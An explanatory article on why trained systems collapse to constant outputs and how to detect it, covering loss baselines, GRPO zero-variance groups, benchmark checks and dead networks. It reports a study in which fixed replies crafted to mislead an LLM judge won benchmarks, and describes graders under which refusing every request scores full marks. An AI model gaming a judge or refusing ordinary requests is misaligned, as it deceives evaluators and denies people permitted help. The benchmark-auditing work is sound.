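# Constant-output collapse in machine learning: causes, and how to detect it during training

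## What a constant output is and why training can settle on one

Constant-output collapse is a machine learning failure in which a trained system gives the same output for every input. For example, a classifier meant to find tumours in medical scans labels every scan "no tumour", including those that show one. A program meant to learn a video game by trial and error stands still for the whole game. A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, gives the same refusal to a request for a soup recipe as to a request for a nerve agent. These systems still run, and each may score fairly well on the measure its training tries to improve.

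A constant output is one that does not depend on the input. It can be a label, a number, an action or a piece of text. A trained system has collapsed when its outputs have become constant or nearly so. A natural measure of this is mutual information, which is how much an observer who sees only the output learns about the input. It is zero for a constant output. It is also zero for a chatbot that picks at random from twenty polite refusals, because the choice of refusal does not depend on the question. A system that works correctly can also have low mutual information, so a low value does not prove collapse. For example, a perfect test for a disease that 1% of patients have comes back negative 99 times in 100, so a single result carries only 0.056 nats of information on average (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

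Collapse can also affect one group of inputs and spare the rest. A wildlife classifier may work on daytime photographs but label every night-time one empty, and if night-time photographs are few, its average score will barely drop. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a mild form of this in healthy networks. They trained models on eight datasets of images and text, then tested them on inputs less and less like the training data, such as sketches in place of photographs. As the inputs became less familiar, the outputs tended to move closer to one fixed value, roughly the best output to give without any information about the input. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals inside the network, so the output came mostly from constants that the network adds regardless of input. However, images altered on purpose to fool a classifier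 moved its outputs away from the fixed value. Speckled noise on face photographs had the same effect in a model that estimates age, perhaps because the model treated rough texture as wrinkles.

### The best constant output

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts to reduce the loss, which measures how wrong the outputs are on average over the training data. The gradient gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Training computes the gradient, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. Where the gradient is zero, the weights stop changing, even if the outputs are still poor.

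Among all the constant outputs a system could give, one has the lowest average loss. This is the best constant output, which Kang and colleagues call the optimal constant solution, or OCS. For N training cases with labels y₁ to y_N, it is the value c that minimises

(1/N) Σ loss(c, yᵢ).

That expression doesn't include the input, so anyone with the labels can work out the best constant before training starts. Which constant is best depends on the loss.

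Squared error is the usual loss for predicting a number. If a model outputs the same value c for every case, its loss on case i is (yᵢ − c)², where yᵢ is the label. The derivative of the average loss over N cases with respect to c is −(2/N) Σ (yᵢ − c), which is zero when c is the mean of the labels. The remaining loss is the variance of the labels. If the labels average 50, the best constant output is 50.

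Classifiers usually output probabilities and train on cross-entropy, which charges the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class. A confident right answer costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a great deal. Suppose a share p of the cases is positive and the model outputs the probability q for everyone. The average cost is

−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q),

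and setting its derivative to zero gives p/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q), which holds only at q = p. With more than two classes the result is the same: the best constant output gives each class its base rate, meaning the share of cases that belong to it.

Accuracy is the share of cases that a system labels correctly. A system that always outputs one class has an accuracy equal to that class's base rate, so the best constant output is the most common class. Randomly mixing in other classes does not raise accuracy. If 1% of cases are positive, a system that labels a random 1% of cases positive is right 0.99² + 0.01² = 98.02% of the time, compared with 99% for a system that labels every case negative.

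### A worked example with 1% positives

Take a disease that one patient in a hundred has, and a new network that outputs 0.5 for everybody. It pays ln 2 = 0.693 nats per case. If it moves to 0.01 for everybody, it pays

−0.01 ln 0.01 − 0.99 ln 0.99 = 0.046 + 0.010 = 0.056 nats.

The loss has fallen by 92%, but the network has not yet used its input. Under the usual rule that a probability above 50% counts as "yes", its accuracy is 99%. Learning to tell the sick from the healthy, which is what the hospital wants, can lower the loss by at most the remaining 0.056 nats.

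Training can also reach a constant output easily. Most classifiers have a bias in the last layer, a number that the network adds to its score for every input. If the bias is ln(0.01/0.99), about −4.6, and the other weights contribute nothing, the network outputs 0.01 for every patient. The gradient on the bias is then zero, and the gradient on the weights applied to the input is generally nonzero but small. In a one-layer classifier, the simplest case, that gradient equals p(1 − p) times the difference between the average positive case and the average negative case, where p is the fraction of positives. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the classes are balanced and 0.0099 when positives are 1%, so the same difference between sick and healthy patients produces a gradient about one twenty-fifth as large. Optimisers that rescale the gradient partly compensate for this.

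Real data can be even more imbalanced. *Classification on imbalanced data*, a tutorial for Google's machine-learning library TensorFlow, uses 284,807 card transactions, of which 492 (0.17%) are fraudulent. Predicting a fraud probability of 0.5 for every transaction gives an average loss of 0.693 nats, while predicting the base rate gives 0.013. The tutorial's network starts near the base rate but learns to vary its output. After one pass through the training data, it caught 12 of the 82 frauds in a separate set of transactions, with an accuracy of 99.84%. Answering "no" every time would have scored 99.82% on the same set. By the twentieth pass the network caught 70 of the 82 frauds, but its accuracy had risen only to 99.96%, so someone watching only accuracy would have seen little sign of the improvement.

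### Rewards, and groups with nothing to compare

In reinforcement learning, the system acts and receives a score, called the reward, instead of being given the right output. Training makes the better-scoring actions more likely. The system chooses its actions by a rule called its policy, which in the cases here is a trained network. The best constant output is then the single action with the highest average reward, which may be to do nothing. Kang and colleagues used a scoring scheme in which a right label scored 1 point, a wrong label −4 and declining to answer 0. With ten equally common classes, naming the same class every time would average 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 points, so a system that ignored its input would do best to decline every time.

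For language models a widely used method is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt the model writes a group of answers (64 of them in that paper) and a grader gives each answer a reward. GRPO turns each reward into an advantage, which measures how the answer did against the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

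Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. The method also penalizes the model for drifting away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning began. This KL penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a mathematics problem and one is right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The group mean is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.242. The right answer gets an advantage of 3.87 and each wrong answer gets −0.26, so a single lucky success pushes the model strongly toward that answer. If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and the advantage formula becomes zero divided by zero. Standard implementations then set the advantage to zero,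 as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains. With right-or-wrong rewards, this happens exactly when the whole group is right or the whole group is wrong. Such a group is called a zero-variance group, a term close to the "zero-variance prompts" of *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026). The model learns nothing from it because no answer did better than another.

Such groups are common in healthy runs too. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all 16 attempts with probability 0.99¹⁶, or 85%, and will fail all 64 attempts 53% of the time. As a model improves, it also produces more groups in which every answer is right. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports that this share rose during training. The recipe discards zero-variance groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed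 ones. Adding this step to the recipe's other changes raised the model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 42% to 50%.

That filter can't help a policy that has fully collapsed, because no group would pass it. If a model gives the same refusal 16 times, a consistent grader gives all 16 the same reward, whether that is 0 or 1. Another answer might earn a far higher reward, but training can't reinforce it until the model produces it by chance.

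*ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward part of the gradient is exactly zero on such zero-variance groups, which leaves only the KL penalty. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports the same thing in an experiment on 190 mathematics problems that a small model had either solved in all of 512 attempts or failed in all of them. The advantage vanished and the penalty dominated the updates. The penalty pulls a model back towards its starting point, which helps against collapse only if the starting point was better. Some recipes, such as *DAPO*, leave the penalty out, in DAPO's case on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from where it began. Without the penalty, a zero-variance group contributes nothing to the gradient.

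The problem also affects methods other than GRPO. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves that the expected gradient for an input is close to zero whenever the rewards for that input vary little, whether the average reward is high or low. The proof covers plain reward maximisation and PPO, an older method that does not compare answers within a group. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) mentions the option of scoring each answer against a fixed number, in which case 16 identical failures do produce an update. But if the model almost always fails in that same way, those updates average out to nearly zero, because changing what the answers are scored against does not make them more varied.

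### Four routes to a constant

The cause of a collapse matters because longer training fixes a constant output that is only a passing stage but reinforces one that the objective rewards. A system can collapse in four main ways, and a single run can combine them.

1. The constant is a normal early stage, because networks often learn the best constant output before they learn to use the input, as Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, showed.
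2. The constant is a cheap near-optimum, as with 1% positives, where using the input would lower the loss further but by so little that training may be slow to do it or may stop first.
3. The constant is the true optimum of the objective as written, as when a grader penalises every harmful reply and never penalises a needless refusal, so that a model which refuses everything gets full marks.
4. The gradient vanishes once the model is there, so that better behaviour exists and would score higher, but nothing in the training signal leads towards it.

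## Before training: find out what a constant output would score

Before training anything, a team can calculate what any constant output would score. This requires only the data and the scoring code, and usually takes minutes. A trained system has to beat that score. The procedure has four steps.

1. List the constant outputs open to the system. A classifier can give any one of its labels to everybody, or the base rate if it outputs probabilities. A model that predicts a number can always give the mean or the median. A language model can return an empty reply, a stock refusal, "I don't know", or the same letter for every multiple-choice question. An agent can end each task at once or repeat one action until time runs out.
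2. Score each of them on the real data with the exact code that the run will use, including any bonus for format or length.
3. Repeat this for each group of inputs that matters, such as the night-time photographs in the wildlife example.
4. Write down the best score and treat it as zero when reading every later result.

Training rewards need this check as much as final metrics do. If a policy that does nothing earns a good return, or a grader gives credit for an empty answer, training may well settle on that behavior.

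### Classification metrics at 1% positives

Most metrics use four counts. In a test for a disease, these are true positives (TP, sick patients the classifier flags), false positives (FP, healthy patients it flags), false negatives (FN, sick patients it misses) and true negatives (TN, healthy patients it clears). If 10 of 1,000 patients have the disease, a classifier that always outputs "no" has TP = 0, FP = 0, FN = 10 and TN = 990. One that always outputs "yes" has TP = 10, FP = 990, FN = 0 and TN = 0.

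The formulas use three ratios. Recall is the share of sick patients that the classifier flags, TP/(TP + FN). Specificity is the share of healthy patients that it does not flag, TN/(TN + FP). Precision is the share of flagged patients who are sick, TP/(TP + FP).

| Metric | Formula | Always "no" | Always "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all cases | 0.990 | 0.010 |
| Balanced accuracy | (recall + specificity) / 2 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
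| F1 for "sick" | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0 | 0.020 |
| Macro-F1 | average of F1 for "sick" and F1 for "healthy" | 0.497 | 0.010 |
| Matthews correlation | (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)) | 0/0, by convention 0 | 0/0, by convention 0 |
| AUROC | chance that a random sick patient gets a higher score than a random healthy one, with a tie counting as half | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Average precision | Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁)Pₙ over all thresholds | 0.010 | 0.010 |
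| Log loss | average of −ln(probability given to the true class) | infinite | infinite |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) and average precision both use the classifier's numerical scores instead of its final labels. To compute average precision, we lower the threshold for a "yes" step by step and record the precision and recall at each step. If every patient has the same score, any threshold that flags one patient flags all of them, which gives a recall of 1 and a precision of 1%.

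Balanced accuracy, AUROC and Matthews correlation are the most useful of these for spotting a constant output, because a constant scores 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on them whatever the base rate. Average precision also works if the reader compares it with the base rate. Here, an average precision of 0.10 is ten times what a constant scores, even though it looks poor.

Accuracy is the worst choice, for the reason given in the last section. Macro-F1 is less obviously misleading. Always predicting "no" scores 0.497, which a reader could easily mistake for the score of a half-working classifier. F1 depends on which class the programmer calls positive. If the code treats "healthy" as positive, always predicting "no" scores 0.995. Always predicting a class with base rate p gives an F1 of 2p/(1 + p) for that class, which is 0.02 at 1%, 0.67 at 50% and 0.95 at 90%. So F1 gives every constant output a low score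 only when the positive class is rare.

Log loss, the cross-entropy of the last section, is infinite if a classifier gives the true class a probability of exactly zero. Software usually avoids this by limiting how close to 0 or 1 a probability can be. With a limit of 10⁻¹⁵, the log loss is 0.345 for a classifier that always predicts "no" with certainty and 34.2 for one that always predicts "yes" with certainty. But a collapsed network is more likely to output the base rate for everybody, which gives the deceptively low log loss of 0.056 from the earlier example.

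AUROC can also mislead, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a network outputs 0.0101 for every sick patient and 0.0100 for every healthy one. Its AUROC is 1.0, but its outputs are almost constant, its log loss is still about 0.056, and at the usual 50% threshold it classifies every patient as healthy. Teams that track AUROC should therefore also track a metric computed from the predicted labels, such as Matthews correlation.

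Constant outputs also produce cases that the metric formulas don't define, and programs handle these cases differently. At this base rate, 37% of batches of 100 patients contain no sick ones. On such a batch AUROC is undefined, and the F1 of always saying "no" is 0/0. If the code replaces 0/0 with 1, always saying "no" gets a perfect F1 on more than a third of the batches. A constant also gives every patient the same score, so the result can depend on how the code handles ties. A home-made AUROC function returns 0 for a constant if it counts only strictly higher scores, and 1 if it also counts equal ones. Code for average precision that ranks tied patients in file order can return 1.0 if the sick patients come first in the file. The check should therefore run the constant through the actual code.

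### Fixed replies that win benchmarks

Open-ended tasks for language models have no labels to count, so benchmarks often use a second language model as a judge. For each of the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval 2.0, the judge picks the better of two replies, one from the tested model and one from a reference model. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2025) entered "null models" in this benchmark and two others. Each null model is a few lines of code that return the same text for every instruction.

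In these 2024 experiments, a fixed reply tailored to each benchmark beat or matched the best real models. It won 86.5% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, after a correction for the judge's bias toward long replies, while the best verified model won 57.5%. It scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto, where the best model scored 82.6, and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, where the best scored 8.96. The judge in all three was GPT-4-1106-Preview, an OpenAI model from late 2023.

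The team had designed the text to mislead the judge. Simpler fixed replies, such as a statement that the response meets every criterion and deserves a high rating, won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, so a routine check with simple constants would have found nothing wrong with that benchmark. The finding is most worrying where a similar judge supplies the training reward, because reinforcement learning then favours any text the judge overrates.

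### Agents that pass by doing nothing

On τ-bench, an agent can score well without trickery. The benchmark tests customer-service agents, which talk to a simulated customer, follow a company's rules and use software tools to read or change a database. It has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, according to *CAST* (2026). The grader compares the final database with the correct one and, on some tasks, also checks the agent's replies for required text.

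In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) ran an agent that stops immediately. It passed 19 airline tasks (38%) and 7 retail tasks (6%). An agent built on GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, had passed 35% of the airline tasks.

The do-nothing agent passes some tasks because their correct end state is no change. In one, a customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund. A competent agent looks up the booking, finds that the ticket is non-refundable, and declines. An agent that does nothing leaves the database in the same state, and it passes too because the grader doesn't check for any particular text.

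The do-nothing agent looks even better on the benchmark's reliability measure, pass^k, which is the probability that k separate attempts at a task all succeed, averaged over the tasks. An agent that passes each task 60% of the time, independently on each attempt, has a pass^8 of 0.6⁸, or 1.7%. The do-nothing agent passes the same 19 airline tasks every time, so it scores 38% for any k.

Zhu and colleagues also tried an agent that outputs the entire database on every task. It passed 40% of airline tasks and 9.6% of retail tasks, because a few tasks require text that the database contains, and the grader accepts that text wherever it appears.

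Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) later found, in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, that an empty record of actions satisfies 5 of the 115 retail tasks, because the answer key for those 5 requires neither a database change nor any output. The earlier study's 6% corresponds to 7 tasks, and a change in the task files between the two studies could explain the difference. Either way, the problem is small in retail and large in airline, so a single figure for τ-bench would understate it for airline. The successor benchmark, τ²-bench, still grades by the final database and the required messages (*Divergent Paths*, 2026), so the same check is worth running there before training on it.

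Deleting the no-change tasks would create a different weakness by removing the penalty for granting every request. A better fix is to require evidence of work, such as looking up the booking and telling the customer why the agent is declining. An easier one is to report separate scores for tasks that need a change and tasks that don't. The do-nothing agent then gets 0% on the first group, and an agent that always complies does badly on the second. This is the idea behind balanced accuracy, which also gives each group equal weight.

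Other benchmarks have the same problem to different degrees. On WebArena, which tests agents on websites, Zhu and colleagues report that a do-nothing agent passes 4.4% of tasks, partly because a language-model judge accepts an empty reply where the correct answer is "N/A". Zhang and colleagues examined their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, in which agents collect trade records from an unreliable data service. Its original scorer checked the format of a submission but did not compare the records with the true ones. An empty data file with tidy accompanying notes scored 0.648 out of 1, and a file of invented records scored 0.987, the same as the correct file. The empty file scores zero when the scorer is replaced with F1 against the true records. By contrast, the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard's scorer rejected every call with empty arguments when the team tested it on 400 entries.

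Few benchmark designers have published this kind of check. Zhu and colleagues propose a checklist that includes reporting the results of trivial agents, such as one that does nothing. Of the ten benchmarks they assessed, only GAIA met that item, with results for a search engine.

### Rescaling so that an uninformative answer earns zero

Once the best constant score is known, a simple formula builds it into every later result:

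rescaled score = (s − b) / (a − b),

where s is the system's score, b is the score of the uninformative answer and a is the score of a perfect answer. An uninformative answer gets 0, a perfect one gets 1, and anything worse than the uninformative answer gets a negative number. Weather forecasters have long used the same calculation under the name "skill score".

Rescaling makes the improvement in the card-fraud network from the last section easier to see. Always answering "no" gives b = 99.82 and a perfect score is a = 100, so the network's rise in accuracy from 99.84% to 99.96% becomes a rise from about 0.11 to about 0.78. For a loss, where lower is better, a perfect score is 0 and the formula becomes 1 − loss/b. In the disease example, b is 0.056, so a log loss of 0.050 gives a rescaled score of only 0.11.

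Some newer benchmarks have this step built in. *Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) gave agents millions of small, similar questions and a budget too small to put each one to a large model, so the agents had to build something cheaper, such as a small classifier. When an agent gives no answer, the benchmark fills in one that carries no information about the question: an empty string for extracting product details, a random label for judging whether a product fits a search, and a probability of 0.5 for detecting AI-written text. The score of these filled-in answers is b in the formula.

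OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol had raw scores of 0.184, 0.198 and 0.500 on the three tasks, which average 0.294. The filler answers score 0.5 on the third task, whose metric is AUROC, and the published totals imply that they score about 0 on the first and 0.198 on the second. The rescaled scores are then

(0.184 − 0) / (1 − 0) = 0.184, (0.198 − 0.198) / (1 − 0.198) = 0 and (0.500 − 0.500) / (1 − 0.500) = 0.

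Their average is 0.061, so the agent did no better than the filler on two of the three tasks. On the third, Anthropic's Opus 5 had an AUROC of 0.713, which rescales to 0.426.

The result depends heavily on which constant answer is used as the baseline. The product-details task shows how a better constant can go unnoticed. In about 1.78 million of its 4.77 million cases, the listing doesn't contain the requested detail, and the right answer is a special "no value" marker. Always giving that marker, which is different from the empty string, would be right 37% of the time. Whether it would also beat the empty string on the benchmark's F1 depends on how the code credits correct "no value" answers. Scoring both constants would settle this.

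If a metric's zero is set below what a constant output would score, a useless answer can look good. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to find and operate specialist scientific models. In one task, the agent estimates the redshift of 20 galaxies (how far the universe's expansion has stretched their light) from images. The metric is R², the rescaling formula applied to squared error. It is 0 for always predicting the mean and 1 for perfect predictions. A language model that answered without tools scored −2.701, far worse than a constant, while the specialist model scored 0.753.

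The study's main measure is the share of the gap between those two scores that an agent closes. An agent that gave the mean redshift for every galaxy would score an R² of 0 and would therefore close 78% of the gap (2.701/3.454). The completed runs closed 75% on average, with a mean R² of −0.109, slightly worse than the constant. To guard against this, the study also requires each run to beat the trivial score by a set margin. For galaxies, the trivial score is 0 and the margin is 0.25, and 53.8% of completed runs failed. For four-choice astronomy questions, the trivial score is 0.25 and the margin is 0.05, and 4.7% failed.

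Always choosing the same letter scores about 25% on multiple-choice questions with four options. A model's accuracy when it sees only the options is a stricter baseline. In *Does Question Really Matter?* (2026), Cao, Pan and colleagues tested 17 language models this way. InternLM-2.5-7B still chose the right ending 74.9% of the time on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, compared with 89.2% when it saw the question. On a scale where the baseline is 0 and a perfect score is 1, that 89.2% becomes 0.86 with the 25% baseline, but only 0.57 with the 74.9% baseline. The options-only answers aren't constant, because they vary with the options, but they don't depend on the question.

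The main cause seems to be that the test questions were in the models' training data. When the team trained one model on 15 subjects of the MMLU benchmark, its options-only accuracy on those subjects rose from 30.8% to 63.1%. On 15 other subjects it rose only from 27.7% to 36.5%.

Some benchmarks instead report the baseline next to the result. *CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had agents take part in psychology experiments through a web browser and reported a "chance floor", the score of an agent that responds at random. The benchmark needs this floor because it gives half marks for an effect that is in the expected direction but not statistically significant, and random answers will often produce one. A constant response, such as pressing the same key throughout, makes some effects impossible to test. The benchmark leaves those effects out of the average and gives a session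 zero only if none of its effects can be tested. This avoids treating a missing measurement as a failure, but an average can then rest on very few effects, so *CogArena* also reports results for just the sessions where at least half of the scoring weight was testable.

### Why a high constant score does not prove collapse

A good score for a constant output shows that the measure is weak, not that any particular model has collapsed. Suppose ten of 1,000 patients have a disease. One classifier predicts "no" for everyone, while another flags ten patients, five of them correctly. The first misses all ten sick patients, and the second misses five and raises five false alarms. Both therefore have an accuracy of 99%, but the Matthews correlation is 0 for the first and 0.49 for the second.

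If the do-nothing agent's 38% on τ-bench airline tasks is set as zero, the GPT-4o agent's 35% becomes (0.35 − 0.38)/(1 − 0.38), or about −0.05. An agent can score this low without being idle. The GPT-4o agent may have completed many bookings correctly and lost points by making changes that the rules forbade, which would need a different fix from inactivity. A poor R² in the galaxy task is also ambiguous, since it could come from a badly chosen constant or from predictions that vary widely and are wrong.

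Only a model's outputs can show whether it has collapsed to a constant. For the two classifiers, it is enough to count the patients each one flagged, which is none for the first and ten for the second. For an agent, the equivalent is to count the tasks that ended without a tool call.

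## The first steps of training: a normal plateau or a dead network

A network that gives the same output for every input after the first few hundred steps may only need more time, or it may never learn anything. The loss curve can look the same in both cases, falling quickly to the level of the best constant output and then flattening. Telling the two apart requires knowing why healthy networks pass through a constant stage and what stops other networks from leaving it.

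### The constant stage in healthy networks

Rubruck and colleagues used a small task with eight inputs. Each input has three correct labels, one from each level of a hierarchy. Labels at the top level apply to more inputs than those lower down, so the best constant output has its highest values for the top-level labels.

The team first studied linear networks, which only multiply the input by matrices of weights and add biases. For these networks, a formula describes the whole course of training. It splits the task into separate parts called modes, each of which links a pattern in the inputs to a pattern in the outputs. A mode's singular value s measures how strong that link is in the data. From a small starting strength a₀, the mode grows along an S-shaped curve:

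a(t) = (s/d) / (1 − (1 − s/(d·a₀)) e^(−2st/τ)),

where d measures how strongly the input pattern appears in the data and τ depends on the learning rate. Modes with larger singular values grow sooner, and the gap is wide. Suppose two modes start at 0.001 and end at 1, with singular values of 1 and 0.5. When the first reaches half its final strength, at t = 3.45τ, the second is only at 3%.

A bias works like an extra input that always equals 1. Because this input is the same for every example, it strengthens the mode that links the average input to the average output and raises that mode's singular value from s to √(s² + 1). This happens even if the bias starts at zero. Rubruck and colleagues prove that this mode has the largest singular value when the data meet certain symmetry conditions, which hold in their task. The network therefore learns the average output first. A bias in the last layer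 speeds this up further, because its gradient does not pass through the small starting weights.

The experiments showed the constant stage in three ways. Early in training, the outputs changed over time but were identical for all eight inputs. The networks' scores for rejecting wrong labels approached those of the best constant output at each level of the hierarchy. The distance between the outputs and the best constant also fell almost to zero. This distance is only informative when measured separately for each input, because a perfect classifier's outputs also match the base rates when averaged over inputs.

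Convolutional networks, a standard type for images, behaved the same way on handwritten digits and small photographs with hierarchical labels. They also did so on a two-digit task in which one digit was twice as common, and on 40 attributes of celebrity faces. On the last two tasks, the result was the same with squared error and with cross-entropy.

Convolutional networks still went through the constant stage without biases, because what ordinary images have in common acts like a bias. The stage disappeared when each class of digit was placed in its own region of a larger image, so that the classes no longer overlapped.

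People showed a similar tendency. Ten volunteers spent about an hour a day for three days learning which three plants went with each of eight planets. Early on, they too often chose the plants that belonged to many planets. A second group of 46 people learned more slowly but showed the same pattern. Linear networks without biases learned the task without this error, so the error is not inherent to the task. Still, overusing common answers is weaker evidence of ignoring the input than a constant output would be, since the volunteers may have been using some information about the planets.

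Transformers, the networks behind most language models, have a related early stage. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a one-layer transformer to add neighbouring numbers in a sequence. After about 50 steps, about 80% of its output tokens matched the next one. The internal vectors at different output positions were also nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of 0.95 (1 means the same direction). The output was not fully constant, because the model soon learned to copy the first number correctly.

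Between steps 50 and 150 the loss barely fell, but the model was making progress. Its attention, the mechanism that selects which earlier tokens to use, was shifting toward the right numbers, and its output was becoming less repetitive. The loss then dropped suddenly. Multiplying the attention on the right numbers by 10 from the start made the model learn sooner, while multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 made the plateau last longer.

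The same stage appears in full-size language models. In OLMo-2 7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, the average similarity fell from 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600. Early versions of Pythia, another open model family, answered many prompts by repeating a single token, such as a line break.

### Networks with a dead layer

Many networks use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which keep positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. In a plain chain of layers, if every unit in one layer outputs zero for every input, the later layers receive no information about the input. The gradient is then zero for the weights of that layer and all earlier ones, so training cannot revive the layer. Training can still adjust the biases after the dead layer. Lu, Karniadakis and Su (2018), in *Collapse of Deep and Narrow Neural Nets*, prove that training then ends at the best constant output,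 which for absolute error is the median of the labels.

A network can be dead before training starts. With the usual random weights and with biases at zero, each unit has a one-in-two chance of outputting zero for a given input, so a layer of N units outputs only zeros with probability (1/2)^N. In a network of L layers, all N units wide except the last, which has no ReLU, the probability that a given input gets lost on the way is

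1 − (1 − (1/2)^N)^(L−1).

For ten layers this gives:

| Units per layer | Probability that a given input is lost |
|---|---|
| 2 | 92.5% |
| 3 | 69.9% |
| 5 | 24.9% |
| 10 | 0.9% |

These figures are upper limits on the chance that the whole network is dead, because a layer can output zeros for one input and not for another. In the experiments, a ten-layer network with two units per layer was trained to compute |x| for x between −1.73 and 1.73. About 90% of runs collapsed, usually to a flat line at the mean of |x|, 0.87, whichever of eight optimisers was used. A network of this width needs only two layers to compute |x| exactly, as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so the failure came from training, not a lack of capacity.

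In a few runs, the network fitted part of the range correctly and output a constant for the rest. Lu and colleagues prove that the gradient is zero in this state too, so a collapse that affects only one group of inputs can also be permanent.

Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values using their mean and spread over the batch, rescued these networks. Replacing ReLU with SELU, which lets negative values through, also worked. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, and weight normalisation did not help.

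Large modern networks are very unlikely to start out dead in this way. With 100 units per layer, the formula gives a probability of about 10⁻²⁹ for ten layers. Many of these networks also have skip connections, which carry information around a layer even if it is dead. A layer can still die later if the learning rate is too high and a large update pushes its biases far below zero.

A network can also become almost constant without any unit outputting exactly zero. Zhang and Yu (2021), in *Variability of Artificial Neural Networks*, found this in untrained networks with sigmoid units, whose outputs always lie between 0 and 1. With eight layers, the network's output already hardly varied with the input. This happens because each layer can shrink the difference between two inputs. If every layer halves it, 20 layers reduce it to about a millionth.

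### Networks that start out favouring one class

An untrained network can put nearly every input in one class even though all its layers work. In *Initial Guessing Bias*, Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2023) gave photographs of cats and dogs to small untrained networks. With one design, the networks usually labelled about half the images "dog". With ReLUs and max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each group, the networks usually labelled almost all or almost none of the images "dog".

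ReLU outputs are never negative, so their average over the data is above zero. The random weights in the next layer turn these averages into a fixed offset for each class, which favours one class on every image. Max pooling and inputs that are not centred on zero, such as pixel values between 0 and 1, increase the offset. Extra layers amplify this bias but do not cause it.

The strength of the bias depends on how large the offsets are compared with the variation between inputs:

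γ = (variance of the offset across random starts) / (variance of a class score across inputs).

For two classes and a very wide network, the theory implies that every split of the inputs between the classes is equally likely when γ = 1. When γ = 100, about 87% of random initializations put more than 95% of the inputs in one class.

This bias limits accuracy until training removes it. If K classes are equally common and the network assigns a share G of the inputs to the class it predicts most often, its accuracy is at most 1 − (G − 1/K). With two classes and G = 95%, the limit is 55%. In the experiments, networks with a stronger initial bias took longer to lose it but could still recover.

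The favoured class shows whether the constant output comes from initialisation or from training. Initial guessing bias favours a class at random, so changing the random seed may change the favoured class. In the constant stage that training produces, the outputs match the base rates whatever the seed.

The placement of normalisation also affects this bias. *Where You Place the Norm Matters* (Francazi, Lucchi and colleagues, 2025) found that normalising after the ReLU gives a balanced start, while normalising before it often leaves or strengthens the bias. Early in training, networks with a biased start were much more accurate on one class than the other, even though the classes were equally common. A team that picks its settings from short trial runs could therefore choose settings that work well only for the favoured class.

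Some loss functions make it harder for a network to escape an initial bias toward one class. *Effects of Initialization Biases on Deep Neural Network Training Dynamics* (Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth, 2025) examines two that reduce or remove the influence of examples whose labels disagree strongly with the model's predictions. If an untrained network is confident in one class, correctly labeled examples from the other classes also lose influence, and these losses can fail to correct the bias. Ordinary cross-entropy gives such examples a large gradient.

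A lasting bias does not always mean collapse. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that untrained transformers strongly prefer certain tokens, and that traces of this preference persist throughout training and are characteristic of the individual model.

### Checking the starting loss and the final bias

Several of the checks below come from *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019), a guide by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. The easiest checks come first.

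The first check is to compare the loss before any training with its expected value. A classifier that gives K classes equal probability has a cross-entropy of ln K, or 2.30 for ten classes. A much higher starting loss means the network strongly favors some classes before it has learned anything, which suggests initial guessing bias or badly scaled inputs. For example, with ten equally common classes, a network that gives one class a probability of 0.99 on every input and splits the rest evenly has a loss of about 6.1.

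A dead network can pass this test, because equal scores for every class give a loss of exactly ln K. The team should therefore also compare the outputs for a few dozen varied inputs. In a healthy network they normally differ at least slightly, while in a dead one they are identical to the last digit. Some healthy networks also start with identical outputs because the designer has set the last layer's weights to zero, but their outputs begin to differ after a few updates, so the team has no reason to wait longer than that.

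The next step is to set the final bias so that the network starts at the base rate. For a yes-or-no classifier with a share π of positives, the right value is

ln(π / (1 − π)),

or −4.6 in the earlier example with 1% positives. For a network that predicts a number, it is the mean of the labels. Karpathy recommends this to remove "hockey stick" loss curves, in which the steep first drop comes only from learning the bias.

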